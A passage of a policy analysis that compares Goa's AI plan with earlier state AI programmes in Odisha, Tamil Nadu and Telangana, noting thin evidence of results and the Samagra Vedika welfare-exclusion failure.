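Odisha has had longer than Goa to carry out its policy. It has since issued guidelines for an AI task force and a technical team, and has appointed "AI Champions" in its departments, according to Tathya. Indus Valley Times lists pilots or early deployments in disease screening, farming advice, flood prevention and spoken services in Odia. The available accounts come largely from the government and don't show whether the services work or how many people use them.

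Less evidence is available for Tamil Nadu and Telangana, although both started earlier. No independent audit of either AI programme seems to be public. For Tamil Nadu, the "reported outcomes" column in Goa's annex lists only government actions, not results for residents: an ethics policy in force, a new institutional framework and a startup policy in operation.

In July a Union minister told the lower house of Parliament that students in Tamil Nadu held 162 of the 686 fellowships awarded under the IndiaAI Mission, according to ANI. That is nearly 24%, from a state with about 5% of India's people. The share reflects well on Tamil Nadu's colleges and students, but it isn't evidence that the state's own mission has worked, because the Union pays for the fellowships.

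The annex reports that Telangana's programme has started, that departments have appointed AI officers and that datasets are being prepared. It doesn't give the number of people trained, although the state set out in 2024 to train 500,000 by 2027 and should be well past halfway by now. The best-documented result of automated decision-making in Telangana comes from an older system, Samagra Vedika, which wrongly cut poor families off from subsidised food. Goa has adopted Telangana's practice of appointing departmental AI officers without evidence that they would prevent a similar failure. Before it copies anything else, Goa could ask Telangana how many people have finished their training and how many of them use AI at work.
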